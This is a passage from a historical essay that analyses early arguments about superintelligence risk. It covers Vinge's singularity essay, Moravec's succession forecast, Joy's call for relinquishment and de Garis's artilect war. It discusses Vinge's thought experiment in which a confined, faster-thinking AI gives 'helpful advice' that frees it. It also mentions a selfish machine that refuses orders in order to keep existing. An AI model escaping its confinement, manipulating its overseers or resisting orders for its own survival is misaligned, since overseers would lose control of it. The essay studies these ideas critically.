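| Value specification | Absent: the right aim is important, but he does not call it difficult | Absent | Silently assumed: otherwise builders could easily make the machines safe |
| Containment | Denied in effect in 1962: the United Nations could control the oracle | Asserted in a weak form: people will need the machine's advice to control it | Silently assumed |
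| Competition | Absent: rivals appear in 1962, but he does not discuss stopping the work | Absent: he wanted the machine early | Asserted |

None of these texts explains why a machine would not be docile. The selfish machine comes closest, since it refuses an order because it wants to go on existing. But Good treated selfishness as a peculiarity some machines might have, and he cared about it only because it could prevent the explosion. He did not consider that even an unselfish machine might try to preserve itself as a means to its other goals, as Omohundro argued more than forty years later.

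## Vernor Vinge's singularity essay of 1993

Vernor Vinge, a mathematician at San Diego State University who also wrote science fiction, adopted Good's idea of an intelligence explosion. Good had hoped that the first ultraintelligent machine would be docile, but Vinge argued that competition would make people build such machines whatever the danger, and that nobody could control them afterwards.

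### From *Omni* to NASA

Vinge first spoke of a "technological singularity" on a scientific panel in 1982, he recalled in an interview quoted in the Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction's entry *Singularity*. He thought that soon after machines reached the human level, people would no longer supply the creative drive behind progress, so the results would be in some sense unknowable. In January 1983 he published about 900 words on the idea in the magazine *Omni*. In *Miscellaneous nonfiction, and a bibliography*, he calls this piece his "first in-print fling at the Singularity".

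In *Omni*, Vinge compared the arrival of superhuman intelligence to the centre of a black hole, which nobody can see into. He was partly describing a problem for science fiction writers like himself. To set a realistic story more than a century ahead, they needed a nuclear war in between to hold progress back enough for the world to remain intelligible.

The mathematician John von Neumann had used the word "singularity" earlier. His colleague Stanislaw Ulam recalled a conversation with him about technology accelerating towards "some essential singularity" in human history. Vinge thought von Neumann had ordinary technical progress in mind, whereas Vinge's own singularity had to be caused by something more intelligent than people.

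He set out the full argument ten years after *Omni*, in a paper for a NASA symposium in March 1993.

### Four routes and a date

In *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), Vinge named four ways superhuman intelligence might arise. Computers might "wake up", or large networks might do so together with their users. Links between people and computers might become so close that the users count as superhuman, or biologists might improve the human brain.

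Three of Vinge's four routes to superhuman intelligence depend largely on better computer hardware, which had improved at a steady rate for decades. From this trend he predicted superhuman intelligence within thirty years. The writer Charles Platt had pointed out that AI enthusiasts had been making such claims for the past thirty years, so Vinge gave specific dates, saying he would be surprised if it happened before 2005 or after 2030.

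Vinge's dates fit the view of most participants at an August 1992 workshop on thinking machines, who expected computers to match the brain's raw power in ten to forty years, between 2002 and 2032. But a minority suspected that single neurons compute far more than generally believed, and that computers might be ten billion times too weak. Others thought the largest computers were already within a factor of a thousand. If computers double in power every eighteen months, they would close a thousandfold gap in about fifteen years and a ten-billionfold gap in about fifty, well past the latest date Vinge gave.

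Vinge conceded that if the larger figure was right, there might be no singularity at all. Hardware performance would level off because engineers could not automate hardware design, and people would enjoy a golden age in which progress had stopped.

Powerful hardware would not be enough, because somebody has to write the software. Vinge expected that work to involve many false starts, so machines would become self-aware only once hardware was well ahead of the brain. This gap between hardware and software is close to the computing overhang that Muehlhauser and Bostrom later described, and it makes a sudden change more likely. The change might surprise even the researchers, who would have thought they were only adjusting some parameters.

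### Runaway progress

In his 1965 paragraph, Good did not say how long each generation of machines would take to design the next. Vinge gave a reason to expect that time to shrink. Animals adapt mostly by natural selection, which tests each change on living creatures over many generations. People can test ideas by simulating them in their heads, so they solve many problems thousands of times faster. Machines that ran such simulations even faster would speed up progress again, including progress in creating even more intelligent machines.

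Vinge called the result a singularity because it is a point where "our models must be discarded". He thought that changes people expected in a million years, if ever, might well come within the next century, and he wondered what the world would be like a month or two, or even a day or two, after the event. He later explained that he had borrowed one part of the term's meaning in physics and mathematics, a place where a simple, smooth model stops working, and did not mean that anything would become infinite.

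A simulation saves time only if it is accurate. Someone who does not know how a drug affects the liver cannot find out by thinking faster, and has to wait for an experiment. Vinge's comparison is therefore a better argument for very fast progress in fields such as mathematics and software than for the world being transformed within days.

In 1998 the economist Robin Hanson arranged the most thorough early criticism of the essay. He reports in *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept* that he invited 34 people to comment and 13 did. Vinge replied to the comments, and a two-week open debate followed on an email list that September.

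Part of the debate in the posts by Finney, Hanson and colleagues (1998) was about speed. Hanson objected that progress had become much faster over the past hundred thousand years while human brains ran no faster, and that computers had become enormously faster over the past century without much effect on the rate of progress. The software developer Hal Finney answered that computers might still be doing too little of the world's thinking to make a difference. Hanson estimated that even if computers came to dominate the economy, the doubling time would be perhaps two years at the present rate of improvement, which he doubted was fast enough for Vinge. His own forecast, in *Is a singularity just around the corner?* (Hanson, 1998), was slower still, as he had found that historical trends point to a change to much faster growth in about a century and a half.

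Hanson's figures come from a period when no machine could do research on its own, so they cannot show what would happen once a machine could. But they do show that faster calculation has not been enough so far, and Vinge had no figures to counter them.

Vinge was less certain than he sounded in his essay. In his replies, he imagined a law that might prevent the singularity, under which the effectiveness of software grows only with the logarithm of hardware power. Making computers a million times as powerful would then bring only twice the gain of making them a thousand times as powerful. He did not claim that the law was true. But when he ranked his scenarios that September, he put a very sudden takeoff first, followed by no singularity because people had failed to manage complex software.

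### Why a ban would fail

Vinge thought that banning the machines, as people do in Frank Herbert's novel *Dune*, would fail even if every government understood the threat and was "in deadly fear of it". He argued that every advance in automation brings an economic, military or even artistic advantage, so banning these advances "merely assures that someone else will get them first".

This applies to each advance along the way as well as the last one. Firms and armies can produce a superintelligence without anyone deciding to build one, if they keep accepting improvements that are useful in themselves. A country that stops at any point falls behind those that go on.

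However, being first is worth less if the machine may destroy whoever builds it. In an invented example, two states each value being first at 10 and being second at −10. If either builds the machine, there is some chance of a catastrophe, which both value at −100 and which cancels any gain from being first. If both build it, each has an even chance of being first. The average results for one of the states are:

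| Chance of catastrophe | This state's choice | If its rival refrains | If its rival builds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | Refrain | 0 | −14.5 |
| 5% | Build | 4.5 | −5 |
| 20% | Refrain | 0 | −28 |
| 20% | Build | −12 | −20 |

At 5%, building is better whatever the rival does. Both states therefore build, and both end up worse off than if neither had. This is the situation Vinge described. At 20%, building is better only if the rival builds too, so a state that was sure its rival would not build would also refrain. Fear therefore makes a difference if governments share it and can check on each other. If they cannot check, they may still race because each expects the other to build.

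History partly supports Vinge. The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972, then secretly ran a very large biological weapons programme, while the United States had given up its own. That is very nearly what he predicted. The United States Congress stopped funding a supersonic airliner in 1971, and Britain and France did get one first, but Concorde never earned back its development costs, so the Americans lost little by stopping. Being first is not always an advantage, though Vinge could answer that better automation is useful to nearly everybody, unlike a faster airliner.

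Biologists offer a more encouraging case. In 1974 a group asked colleagues around the world to put off certain experiments that combined the DNA of different organisms. Researchers seem to have complied until the following year, when a conference at Asilomar, in California, replaced the pause with safety rules. But the pause was short, the field was small, and everyone expected the work to resume.

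Stopping AI would require a lasting ban on a technology that offers a large advantage and has many competitors pursuing it, and none of these cases combines all three. They suggest that competition makes restraint difficult, especially where cheating is easy to hide, but not impossible. Cheating might also be harder to hide than Vinge assumed, because his first three routes depend on better hardware, and a chip factory is much harder to conceal than a program.

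Vinge later became wary of arguments from inevitability. When Eliezer Yudkowsky, then a young writer on AI, argued in 1998 that the singularity was both good and nearly inevitable, Vinge was strongly drawn to agree. But he noted that many successful ideologies had combined the same two claims, whether or not they were true. He also described how competition could make the outcome worse. Two states with military superintelligence programmes, each convinced that the first to succeed would win permanently, might take enormous risks in the last hours of the race, which he thought "might be a real extinction event".

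His objection to suppressing research also seems to have become more practical. Orban (2024), in *Remembering Vernor Vinge*, recalls agreeing with him in 2008 that misguided attempts at suppression might only push the work to places where it was harder to control. Anyone who wants a ban has to deal with that problem, including the computer scientist Bill Joy, who in 2000 called for people to give up the research. It is a reason to design a ban carefully or to prefer other measures, but it doesn't prove that every ban must fail.

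### A prisoner who thinks a million times faster

Eric Drexler, whose book *Engines of Creation* (1986) had made nanotechnology widely known, agreed with Vinge that superhuman machines were coming and were a threat. But he thought their owners could confine them, examine their results and use those results safely.

Vinge asked readers to imagine being locked in their own homes, able to exchange only limited data with masters who think a million times more slowly. If a master takes five minutes to read a message, the prisoner has more than nine years to plan the next one. Vinge had little doubt that the prisoner would eventually produce "helpful advice" that also happened to set him free.

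The masters keep the prisoner for his advice, which is useless to them unless they act on it. He might, for example, give them the design for a useful machine that also does something they have not noticed. They could refuse to use anything they do not fully understand, but then they would lose much of the benefit of having a prisoner more capable than themselves. Anyone who confines a machine in order to benefit from it faces the same choice.

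The thought experiment is weaker in other respects. Extra time to think does not give the prisoner extra information. To learn how his guards will react to a message, he has to wait for their reaction, even if the wait lasts centuries for him. Owners could also get some use from the machine while accepting only answers that are easy to check, such as the factors of a large number.

More importantly, Vinge assumed without argument that the prisoner wants to get out. He asked readers to put themselves in the prisoner's place, and any person would want to leave. A machine that did not care where it was could think for 2,700 years and never plan an escape. To apply the thought experiment to machines in general, Vinge needed the convergent-subgoals premise.

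### Rules that make a worse product

Owners might instead build rules into the machine's mind, like the laws for robots in Isaac Asimov's stories. Vinge thought that rules strict enough to be safe would make the machine clearly less able than one without them, so competition would favour the more dangerous model. He did not say that a superhuman machine would find a way round the rules.

So this part of his case against control depends on competition. If governments could enforce safe rules on everybody, his argument doesn't show that the rules would fail, only that they would have drawbacks. His claim about markets is also too general. A machine that might ruin its owner is a poor purchase however clever it is, and a careful buyer would pay for a rule against that. Competition works against safety mainly when the harm falls on other people or when buyers underestimate it. Both are plausible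 for a machine that could endanger everyone, especially if its owner is in a hurry.

### Weak and strong superhumanity

The prisoner in the thought experiment has what Vinge called "weak superhumanity", a mind like a person's that runs much faster. Strong superhumanity would be a better kind of mind. To show the difference, he asked whether a dog's mind, run fast enough to live through a thousand years of dog life, would ever arrive at a human insight. He evidently thought not, unless somebody also rewired it.

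Vinge expected a weakly superhuman mind, one that differs from a human mind only in speed, to burn out within a few weeks of outside time. At a million times human speed, though, three weeks would be about 57,000 years for that mind. He thought strong superhumanity was the better guide to what would follow the singularity. If a mind that is only faster can escape from confinement, a strongly superhuman one presumably can too.

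Vinge hoped that people could reach superhumanity themselves. He called this intelligence amplification and thought it was probably much easier than building an AI from nothing, because human evolution had already solved the hardest problems. He said a person with a PhD and a good computer could probably already get full marks on any written intelligence test. In *The Singularity*, a slightly reworded version of the essay, Vinge (1993) suggested letting teams of people and computers into chess tournaments and developing direct links between brains and machines. He guessed that the Internet, which combines people and computers, might bring about the singularity first.

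Vinge had hoped that amplifying human intelligence would be clearly safer, but he was sure only that it might give people more options. One of his reviewers pointed out that amplifying a few individuals would create a "rather sinister elite". Vinge added that millions of years of evolution have led people to treat competition as deadly, and that amplification would build on this tendency. He thought a mind designed from nothing might be kinder than one that grew out of "fang and talon".

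### If nobody can predict it, why fear it?

Vinge thought that life after the singularity could be "pretty bad" and that humanity might die out. He was more frightened by a world in which superhuman minds used minds of roughly human ability as components, for tasks such as processing signals. He suggested thinking of the different ways people treat animals to imagine how such minds might treat their inferiors.

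But Vinge had also said that our models fail beyond the singularity. In a 1995 interview with *Wired*, quoted in a collection of predictions at Elon University, he went further and called things after it "completely unknowable". If that is literally true, nobody can know that the future will be dangerous or choose a better path towards it. Yet Vinge hoped people could choose a better path, and compared the singularity to an avalanche that they might start in a less harmful way.

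Vinge's critics concentrated on this claim in 1998, and he largely gave it up. His intuition still favoured the strong version, but he defended only the claim that superhuman progress would be "qualitatively less understandable" than past progress. Hanson (1998), in *Singularity*, found it hard to object much to this weaker claim, and accepted that Vinge had not meant "unknowable" literally.

The weaker claim is compatible with a warning. In the email debate, Finney considered the popular comparison in which people are to superhuman minds as insects are to people. A butterfly understands nothing about human society, but its instinct to avoid large animals sometimes saves it from a human with a net. People might similarly make a few crude but useful predictions about minds they could not understand.

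By 2007 writers were using "singularity" for several different ideas. Yudkowsky (2007) separated three of them, each with a modest and a strong form:

| Meaning | Modest claim | Strong claim |
|---|---|---|
| Accelerating change | Technology feeds on itself, so the past is a poor guide to how much will change | Progress follows smooth curves, so people can date future inventions fairly precisely |
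| Event horizon | Minds better than ours will make the future far stranger than new gadgets would | Nobody can predict anything that such minds will do |
| Intelligence explosion | More intelligent minds can improve intelligence further | Each improvement leads to more than one other of similar size, up to physical limits |

Although the modest claims support one another, the strong ones tend to conflict. For example, nobody can extend today's smooth curves to 2099 if unpredictable minds take over long before then. Yudkowsky listed Vinge under the event horizon, but Vinge's essay contains all three ideas. Vinge used the steady improvement of hardware to date the singularity, Good's intelligence explosion to explain its speed, and the event horizon to describe what follows. His dates are compatible with the event horizon because they concern only the time before superhuman minds exist.

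Yudkowsky illustrated the strong event-horizon claim with Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion in 1997. You would have to play chess as well as Deep Blue to know where it would move. But an ordinary player facing it could predict the result without predicting a single move, because he knew its programmers had built it to win. We could predict in the same way that superhuman machines will be dangerous, but only if we know something about their goals.

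Vinge argued that superintelligent machines would not be humanity's tools, any more than people are the tools of rabbits or robins. That may be true, but it does not establish what the machines would want. People harm animals because they want meat, land and other things, and Vinge gave no reason why a machine would want anything that people have. He also suggested that a mind designed from scratch might be more benign than one based on "fang and talon". This weakens the comparison, since such a mind might lack the evolved motives behind the way people treat other species.

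Vinge himself came to doubt the comparison with our treatment of animals. In a short essay of 1996, attached to his replies to Hanson's commentators, he wrote that people who reason from that comparison have much to fear, but that other models may fit better. Bacteria exchange genes across species, and when a company fails, its staff and their knowledge move elsewhere. Competition among superhuman minds might be like that, with the losers still taking part. This analogy is no better supported than the first, and there is little basis for choosing between them without an account of what goals machines would have.

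### Vinge's premises

| Premise | Mark in the 1993 essay |
|---|---|
| Feasibility | Argued for: hardware improves steadily, and there are four routes |
| Explosion | Argued for: faster simulation shortens each step |
| Power | Argued for, though thinly: a fast mind can outwit slow ones, and people dominate animals |
| Goal independence | Silently assumed: otherwise superhuman minds would treat people well |
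| Convergent subgoals | Silently assumed: the prisoner wants to escape because a person would |
| Value specification | Silently assumed: otherwise builders could give a machine good goals and would need neither locks nor strict rules |
| Containment | Argued for: advice can free a prisoner, and safe rules make a worse product |
| Competition | Argued for |

Goal independence could almost be marked "asserted" for Vinge's essay, which comes close to saying that intelligence does not make a mind kind. Vinge mentioned a "Meta-Golden Rule", which he remembered as Good's, of treating your inferiors as you would like your superiors to treat you. He called it a wonderful idea but said that most of his friends did not believe in it, because it is so hard to say what a superior mind would gain by following it. He left open whether such kindness was plausible.

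## Moravec, Joy and de Garis: succession, relinquishment and war

Vinge never explained why a superhuman machine would want anything that people have. Three writers of the same period each predicted a catastrophe, or what most people would call one, that needs no such explanation. The roboticist Hans Moravec expected market competition to displace people. The computer scientist Bill Joy feared what malicious or careless people would do with new technologies. Hugo de Garis, who built artificial brains, expected billions of people to die in a war over whether to build superhuman machines.

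### How robots price people out

Moravec, of Carnegie Mellon University, gave his forecast in *Mind Children* (1988) and *Robot* (1999). He based his estimate of when robots would match people on the retina, the part of the nervous system that scientists understood best. In a talk, *Robots Inherit Human Minds* (1994), he estimated that a computer needs about a billion calculations a second to do a retina's job, and ten thousand times as many to do a whole brain's. Computers had been getting a thousand times faster every twenty years, so he expected robots with the brainpower of reptiles by 2010 and of people by 2040. In *Rise of the Robots* he predicted that robots would start to rival human intelligence in 2050.

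Firms would adopt these robots because their competitors did. A speaker on the panel *Will Spiritual Robots Replace Humanity by 2100* recalled the slogan "automate, emigrate, or evaporate" from the late 1980s, when American companies were losing to Japanese ones.

Moravec compared what would follow with the fate of South America's marsupials. After a land bridge joined the two Americas, northern mammals with slightly better metabolisms and nervous systems wiped out nearly all the marsupials within a few thousand years. In a passage that Joy quoted from *Robot*, Moravec argued that robots would do the same to people in a completely free market. Robot industries would compete for matter, energy and space, raising their prices until people could no longer afford them.

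Suppose a hectare of land can feed one person, and a robot firm can use it to make goods worth $50,000 a year. Firms will bid the rent up to nearly that amount. A woman who wants the hectare for food cannot sell her labour for more than it would cost to have a robot do the same work, say $2,000 a year. She loses the land even though no machine wishes her harm. Her wages may also be too low to live on, even though, as economists would point out, the least productive worker still has a comparative advantage in something and so has something to sell.

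In *The Age of Robots*, Moravec also imagines robots running the farms and factories while nearly all people work to amuse other people. Today, service workers can buy food because farm and factory workers spend some of their wages on services. Robots would not, so money would stop returning to people. In what he calls the "ridiculous extreme", robots would fill warehouses with goods that nobody could pay for. The robots' owners would still have money, but he expected everyone else to vote to change the system.

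His remedy was to tax the robot industries and pay the proceeds out as pensions, while lowering the retirement age "towards birth". In the invented example, a 10% tax on the output of ten hectares would raise $50,000, enough to rent another hectare for somebody to live on. People would have plenty as long as they controlled the government and the government controlled the companies. To keep the companies under control, Moravec wanted to build laws into their artificial minds, including clauses that would make law-abiding companies act together against a rogue. Vinge had objected that safe rules make a worse product, but this matters less if every company has to have them. Moravec expected the companies to find "creative interpretations" of the laws, and thought a period of tuning would deal with that.

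Moravec did not expect this arrangement to last beyond Earth. Companies would move dangerous research to asteroids, where nobody would tax or restrict it. People who wanted to turn themselves into robots would have to give up their legal status as humans and leave Earth, with a payment to set themselves up in space. Far from human voters, the companies would redesign themselves, and their built-in laws would matter less and less. Anyone who failed to keep up with the neighbours would probably be "eaten", including people who left Earth too late. Finney (1997) summarised Moravec's forecast in *Artilects and Cosmists vs Terrans*, writing that the machines in space would leave Earth alone for some time, but the stability would be temporary.

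### Why Moravec did not mind

The Futurist (1999) reported that Moravec did not lament the displacement of humans by machines, because he saw the machines as "children of our minds", which would grow from us, learn our skills and share our goals and values. He seems to have assumed that what matters about humanity is its skills and values rather than its biology, and that the machines would carry these on. If both assumptions are true, the end of biological humanity is more like one generation giving way to the next than like an extinction.

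The first premise leaves out the people alive at the time. Parents may be glad if their children surpass them, but they don't usually expect the children to outbid them for food. Moravec's proposals partly address this, since people could either live on pensions through a long retirement or convert and become successors themselves.

The second premise is hard to reconcile with his own account of competition. If Darwinian selection is the "final arbiter" among machines in space, as Moravec wrote, they will end up with whatever values help them survive. He replied that decency is one of those values. Immortal beings with enormous memories would know who had cheated whom, so trustworthy ones would get more business. This explains why the machines would treat trading partners well, but people might have nothing to trade. Machines that broke promises to people might still lose the trust of other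 machines, which would give some protection, but only to people who had been promised something.

In *Why the future doesn't need us*, Joy (2000) rejected the second premise. He thought that a robot's existence would probably be nothing like a human one, and that the robots "would in no sense be our children".

Moravec's forecast shows that people could lose control of the future even if every machine does exactly what its owner wants. Each decision to automate might be voluntary and even sensible. Stating the machines' goals accurately would not prevent this loss of control unless those goals also protected the people the machines put out of work.

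Kevin Warwick, a professor of cybernetics at the University of Reading, made a blunter forecast in *March of the Machines* (1997). He reasoned that people dominate the Earth because they are the most intelligent species, and that machines may soon be more intelligent and will then dominate instead. This covers the feasibility and power premises, but it assumes without saying so that machines able to dominate people would have a reason to do it. Unlike Moravec, Warwick presented their rule as a threat. He later had surgeons connect electronics to the nerves in his arm, partly because he hoped that people could keep up with machines by merging with them.

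### Joy and the power of small groups

Joy was a co-founder and the chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems. He became alarmed in 1998 after meeting the inventor Ray Kurzweil, who gave him part of a forthcoming book about people merging with machines. The book quoted a passage by Theodore Kaczynski, the Unabomber, whose bombs had killed three people. Kaczynski described how people might leave more and more decisions to machines, because machines made better ones, until switching them off "would amount to suicide". Joy considered Kaczynski criminally insane but thought the passage had some merit. He described his worries in a short talk in October 1999, *Technology and Humanity Reach Crossroads*, which he expanded into the essay for *Wired*.

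The essay concerns genetic engineering, nanotechnology and robotics. Joy argued that nuclear weapons had required rare materials and closely guarded information, at least for a time, so few besides governments could build them. The new technologies would require only knowledge, which would let small groups and even individuals cause mass destruction. They could also replicate themselves. Unlike a bomb, which explodes once, an engineered plague would spread, and so would "gray goo", a mass of microscopic machines that turn living things into copies of themselves.

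The number of people who can cause a disaster makes a great difference. Suppose that ten governments could each cause one, and that each has a 1 in 1,000 chance of doing so in any year. The chance that at least one of them does is about 1% a year. If a million individuals could do it, each with only a 1 in 1,000,000 chance, the figure is about 63%. (Both calculations use invented numbers and assume that the chances are independent.)

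Joy thought that computers a million times as powerful as those of 2000 would make intelligent robots possible by 2030, and that such robots would soon make improved copies of themselves. But most of his argument does not depend on intelligent machines. Gray goo would not have to be intelligent, and an intelligent person could design a plague without the help of an intelligent machine. A superintelligence that obeyed its owner perfectly would make the danger Joy described worse, because the owner might use it to design a plague.

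Joy considered defences but thought the side effects of developing them would be at least as dangerous as the threats. Drexler had proposed a kind of immune system for the biosphere, made of tiny machines that would destroy harmful replicators. Joy objected that it might attack the biosphere, as a person's immune system sometimes attacks the body. He also thought that colonising space would leave most people behind, and that the same dangers might follow the colonists. He concluded that the only realistic choice was relinquishment, which meant giving up the most dangerous technologies by "limiting our pursuit of certain kinds of knowledge".

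### The bomb and the germ

For Joy, the atomic bomb showed what happens when scientists don't stop in time. The physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer led the work at Los Alamos because he feared Hitler would get the bomb first. When Germany surrendered, some of the physicists thought they should stop, but Oppenheimer argued for continuing. Joy suspected the real reason was momentum, since the first test was so close. In 1946 the United Nations considered a plan for international control but never adopted it. The Soviet Union tested a bomb in 1949, and by 1955 both superpowers had tested hydrogen bombs.

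Joy took hope from the United States' decision to stop developing biological weapons without waiting for other countries to do the same. It gave them up because they would take enormous effort to invent and then be easy for terrorists and hostile states to copy. This is a good answer to Vinge's claim that whoever holds back merely lets somebody else get there first. If rivals can easily copy an invention, the inventor gets little advantage and may be arming its enemies. But Joy also counted the 1972 treaty against biological weapons as a success, although the Soviet Union had secretly broken it.

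The comparison is weaker for the technologies Joy wanted to restrict, because a company may lose a fortune by giving up nanotechnology, whereas an army loses little by giving up anthrax. Joy admitted that the commercial and military uses of the new technologies are hard to separate, and that inspectors would have to intrude on trade secrets and private life on an unprecedented scale.

The bigger problem is enforcement. Relinquishment seems urgent because knowledge alone could be enough to cause a catastrophe, but that also means inspectors would have no uranium mines or large factories to watch. Joy's best reply is that people should stop before the knowledge exists, because nobody can take it back afterwards. But that requires deciding which research to stop, and he never gave a list.

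### Kurzweil's reply

The philosopher Max More, a leading advocate of using technology to improve human beings, responded scornfully to Joy in *Embrace, Don't Relinquish, the Future* (2000). He called Joy's ideas about relinquishment unrealistic and accused him of ignoring earlier work on the subject.

Kurzweil gave a fuller answer in *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), where he distinguished giving up whole fields from giving up particular dangerous capabilities. He thought giving up a whole field was unworkable. A government could not stop nanotechnology by closing a single project, because engineers in thousands of laboratories make things smaller for ordinary reasons. A ban that covered them all would need something like a totalitarian state, and it would deprive people of cures for diseases. It would also drive the work underground, where the least responsible people would have the expertise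 and nobody else would know how to defend against them.

He did support narrow bans, for example on building machines that can replicate in the natural environment. For the remaining danger he relied on defences, and pointed out that programmers had kept the damage from computer viruses tolerable. That precedent is not very reassuring, because programmers learned from thousands of attacks that killed nobody, whereas the first engineered plague might kill millions before anyone had learned much. Joy had already noted in his essay that replication on a network at worst disables machines.

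In October 2005 Joy and Kurzweil published an article in *The New York Times* that condemned the publication of the genome of the 1918 influenza virus. They evidently agreed that some knowledge was too dangerous to spread. They still disagreed, mostly about how much to give up. Kurzweil's case for a narrow ban was better, because a narrow ban is much easier to define and enforce. But it protects people only if somebody recognises the danger before the information is published.

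### De Garis and the artilect war

*The 21st. Century Artilect* (de Garis, 1990), written in 1989, gave an early version of the argument that de Garis developed into a book, *The Artilect War* (2005). A 2001 draft of the book survives. An "artilect", short for "artificial intellect", is a machine of godlike intelligence. De Garis expected the question of whether to build artilects to dominate twenty-first-century politics. "Cosmists" would want to build them as the next step in evolution, even at the risk of human extinction. "Terrans" would accept almost any sacrifice to prevent this.

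In a conference paper also called *The Artilect War*, de Garis calculated how far artilects might surpass people. A brain has about 10¹¹ neurons, each with about 10⁴ connections that signal up to ten times a second, which gives 10¹⁶ bits per second. If engineers could store one bit on each atom, an artilect the size of an asteroid could process 10⁵² bits per second, 10³⁶ times the brain's rate. This calculation compares hardware rather than intelligence, and de Garis himself noted that the best supercomputers were already close to the brain's rate but far from intelligent.

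The obvious compromise between the two camps would be to limit machine intelligence. De Garis expected governments to try this after a disaster involving machines, but he thought firms, armies and trading nations would resist and committed Cosmists would go underground. Others proposed that people become artilects by adding parts to their brains. He replied that people would not all convert at the same pace. A grain of suitable material in a baby's brain would do so much more thinking than the rest of the brain that Terrans would no longer consider the child human. They would be even more frightened because they could not tell such people from anyone else. Even if the Cosmists moved to a distant asteroid, he argued, their artilects could come back.

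De Garis thought the Cosmists could not prove that their machines were safe, because he expected engineers to build them much as he built artificial neural circuits. He made random changes to the circuits, tested the results, kept the best ones and repeated the process. This can produce circuits that work well but that nobody understands. He therefore expected Terrans to dismiss any estimate of the risk. He thought they would refuse to allow tests too, because a machine might suddenly become far more intelligent during one.

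Because the two sides cannot compromise, each has a reason to attack early. Terrans must strike before artilects exist, because they would lose afterwards. Cosmists know this and arm themselves, which gives the Terrans more reason to hurry. De Garis thought the Terrans would accept killing a few million Cosmists to save billions of people. If artilects had a 1% chance of killing all 8 billion people, preventing their creation would save 80 million lives on average, so killing 5 million might look justified to somebody who cared only about numbers.

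This reasoning depends on a quick victory. If the Cosmists fight back and the war kills 4 billion people, it kills more people than it can be expected to save unless the chance of extinction was above 50%. A Terran could reply that extinction would also prevent all future generations, which makes the threshold much lower. But a war on that scale might also destroy civilisation, so sensible Terrans would have strong reasons to prefer inspections, even imperfect ones.

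De Garis's other evidence for the war is thin. He estimated the deaths by extrapolating from the Napoleonic Wars (1 million), the First World War (20 million) and the Second (50 to 100 million). That trend might suggest how deadly another great war would be, but not whether one will happen. He also asked his lecture audiences to vote, and they usually split about evenly between the two camps. In the 2001 draft, however, he expected most people to side with the Terrans once the machines became frightening, and nearly every government to follow. The Cosmists would by then be a few hundred people hiding on an asteroid with weapons that could devastate the Earth, which is close to what Joy feared from small groups.

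De Garis's war also requires machine intelligence to improve slowly, because people would have no time to fight about it if one machine could surpass everyone in an afternoon. He believed that an intelligence explosion would happen eventually, but probably not within about fifty years, which would leave time for accidents to happen and for political parties and armies to form.

Such a war adds a danger that does not depend on what the machines would do. People could fight over artilects that would have been harmless, or that nobody would have managed to build, if enough people believed in the threat. De Garis called himself a Cosmist in private and a Terran in public, and he kept building artificial brains because he thought the dangerous ones were still decades away.

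### The premises in all three

| Premise | Moravec | Joy | De Garis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feasibility | Argued for: computers will match the brain | Argued for: hardware will keep improving until about 2030 | Argued for: atomic-scale hardware, and brain science to show how to use it |
| Explosion | Asserted: robots will design their successors, though displacement needs no sudden leap | Absent: he feared fast copying, not fast self-improvement | Denied for the next fifty years or so |
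| Power | Argued for: superior competitors displace inferior ones | Absent from the main argument, where people do the harm | Asserted: exterminating people would be easy |
| Goal independence | Asserted: robots could enjoy serving people, and rogues could have unpleasant goals | Absent from the main argument | Asserted: nobody could be sure that artilects would respect their makers |
| Convergent subgoals | Argued for in another form: competition eliminates machines that fail to gain resources | Absent | Absent: artilects might kill people "for whatever reason" |
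| Value specification | Denied: tuned laws would make companies trustworthy | Absent | Argued for in another form: nobody can predict what an evolved mind will do |
| Containment | Denied on Earth, but the laws weaken in space | Argued for, about replicators rather than superintelligence | Asserted: even a test might get out of control |
| Competition | Argued for: firms must automate to survive | Denied: rivalry is strong, but people can still agree to stop | Argued for: firms and armies will resist any limit |

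Moravec's entry for convergent subgoals is the most interesting because it relies on selection. Machines that fail to gather resources go out of business or get eaten, so the survivors gather resources even if they never worked out that resources are useful for their goals.

### Who held these views in 2025

The computer scientist Richard Sutton, who shared the 2024 Turing Award, is the most prominent recent defender of succession. In a September 2025 interview with Dwarkesh Patel, he argued that digital minds or enhanced humans will inevitably take over from present-day humans, because no world authority can prevent it and the most intelligent beings tend to gain resources and power. Like Moravec, he suggested that people could see the machines as their offspring.

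Relinquishment has more supporters, though most now want to give up only superintelligence. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a group that campaigns on the risks of AI, published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely and the public strongly supports it. Joy would have had to give up much more, because he also feared engineered plagues, which people could create without superintelligence.

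Few people believe in de Garis's two camps, but his first-strike reasoning reappeared in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang. They expected a state that feared a rival's AI project to sabotage it through cyberattacks or, in the extreme case, by bombing its data centres. The attackers in their scenario are governments afraid of losing power to another country, and some of these governments might be building the same machines.

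## Superintelligence in the first studies of existential risk, 1998–2003

Moravec, Joy and de Garis each wrote about the catastrophe they expected, whereas a general study of human extinction has to compare machines with asteroids, plagues and nuclear war. The philosopher John Leslie made such a comparison in 1996 and gave machines very little space. In 2002, Bostrom ranked a badly programmed superintelligence fourth among the ways intelligent life might suddenly end.

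### A minor entry in Leslie's list

Leslie, of the University of Guelph in Canada, published *The End of the World* in 1996. His list of dangers, reproduced in the Times Higher Education review *Apocalypse sooner or later* (1996), includes nine man-made risks that he thought people often fail to recognise. "Disasters connected with computers" are fourth, after an unwillingness to rear children, genetic engineering and nanotechnology. None of the book's seven chapters is about machines.

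Leslie worried a good deal about ordinary computers. In *The end is nigh* (Leslie, 1996), an article about the book, he pointed out that computers controlled nuclear weapons, to a degree governments kept secret, and ran information systems that might break down catastrophically. He considered computers a nearer threat than runaway nanotechnology, which he thought was probably two or three centuries away.

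Leslie also knew that some AI researchers expected computers to overtake people within a century, and that several thought it might be good if computers replaced everybody. He objected that a computer might be very clever without being conscious, so a world of computers might contain no lives worth living. This is a stronger reply to Moravec than Joy's remark that robots would not be our children, because Leslie identifies what the world would lose. He added that the computers themselves might soon be working to replace us, but he did not explain why they would want to.

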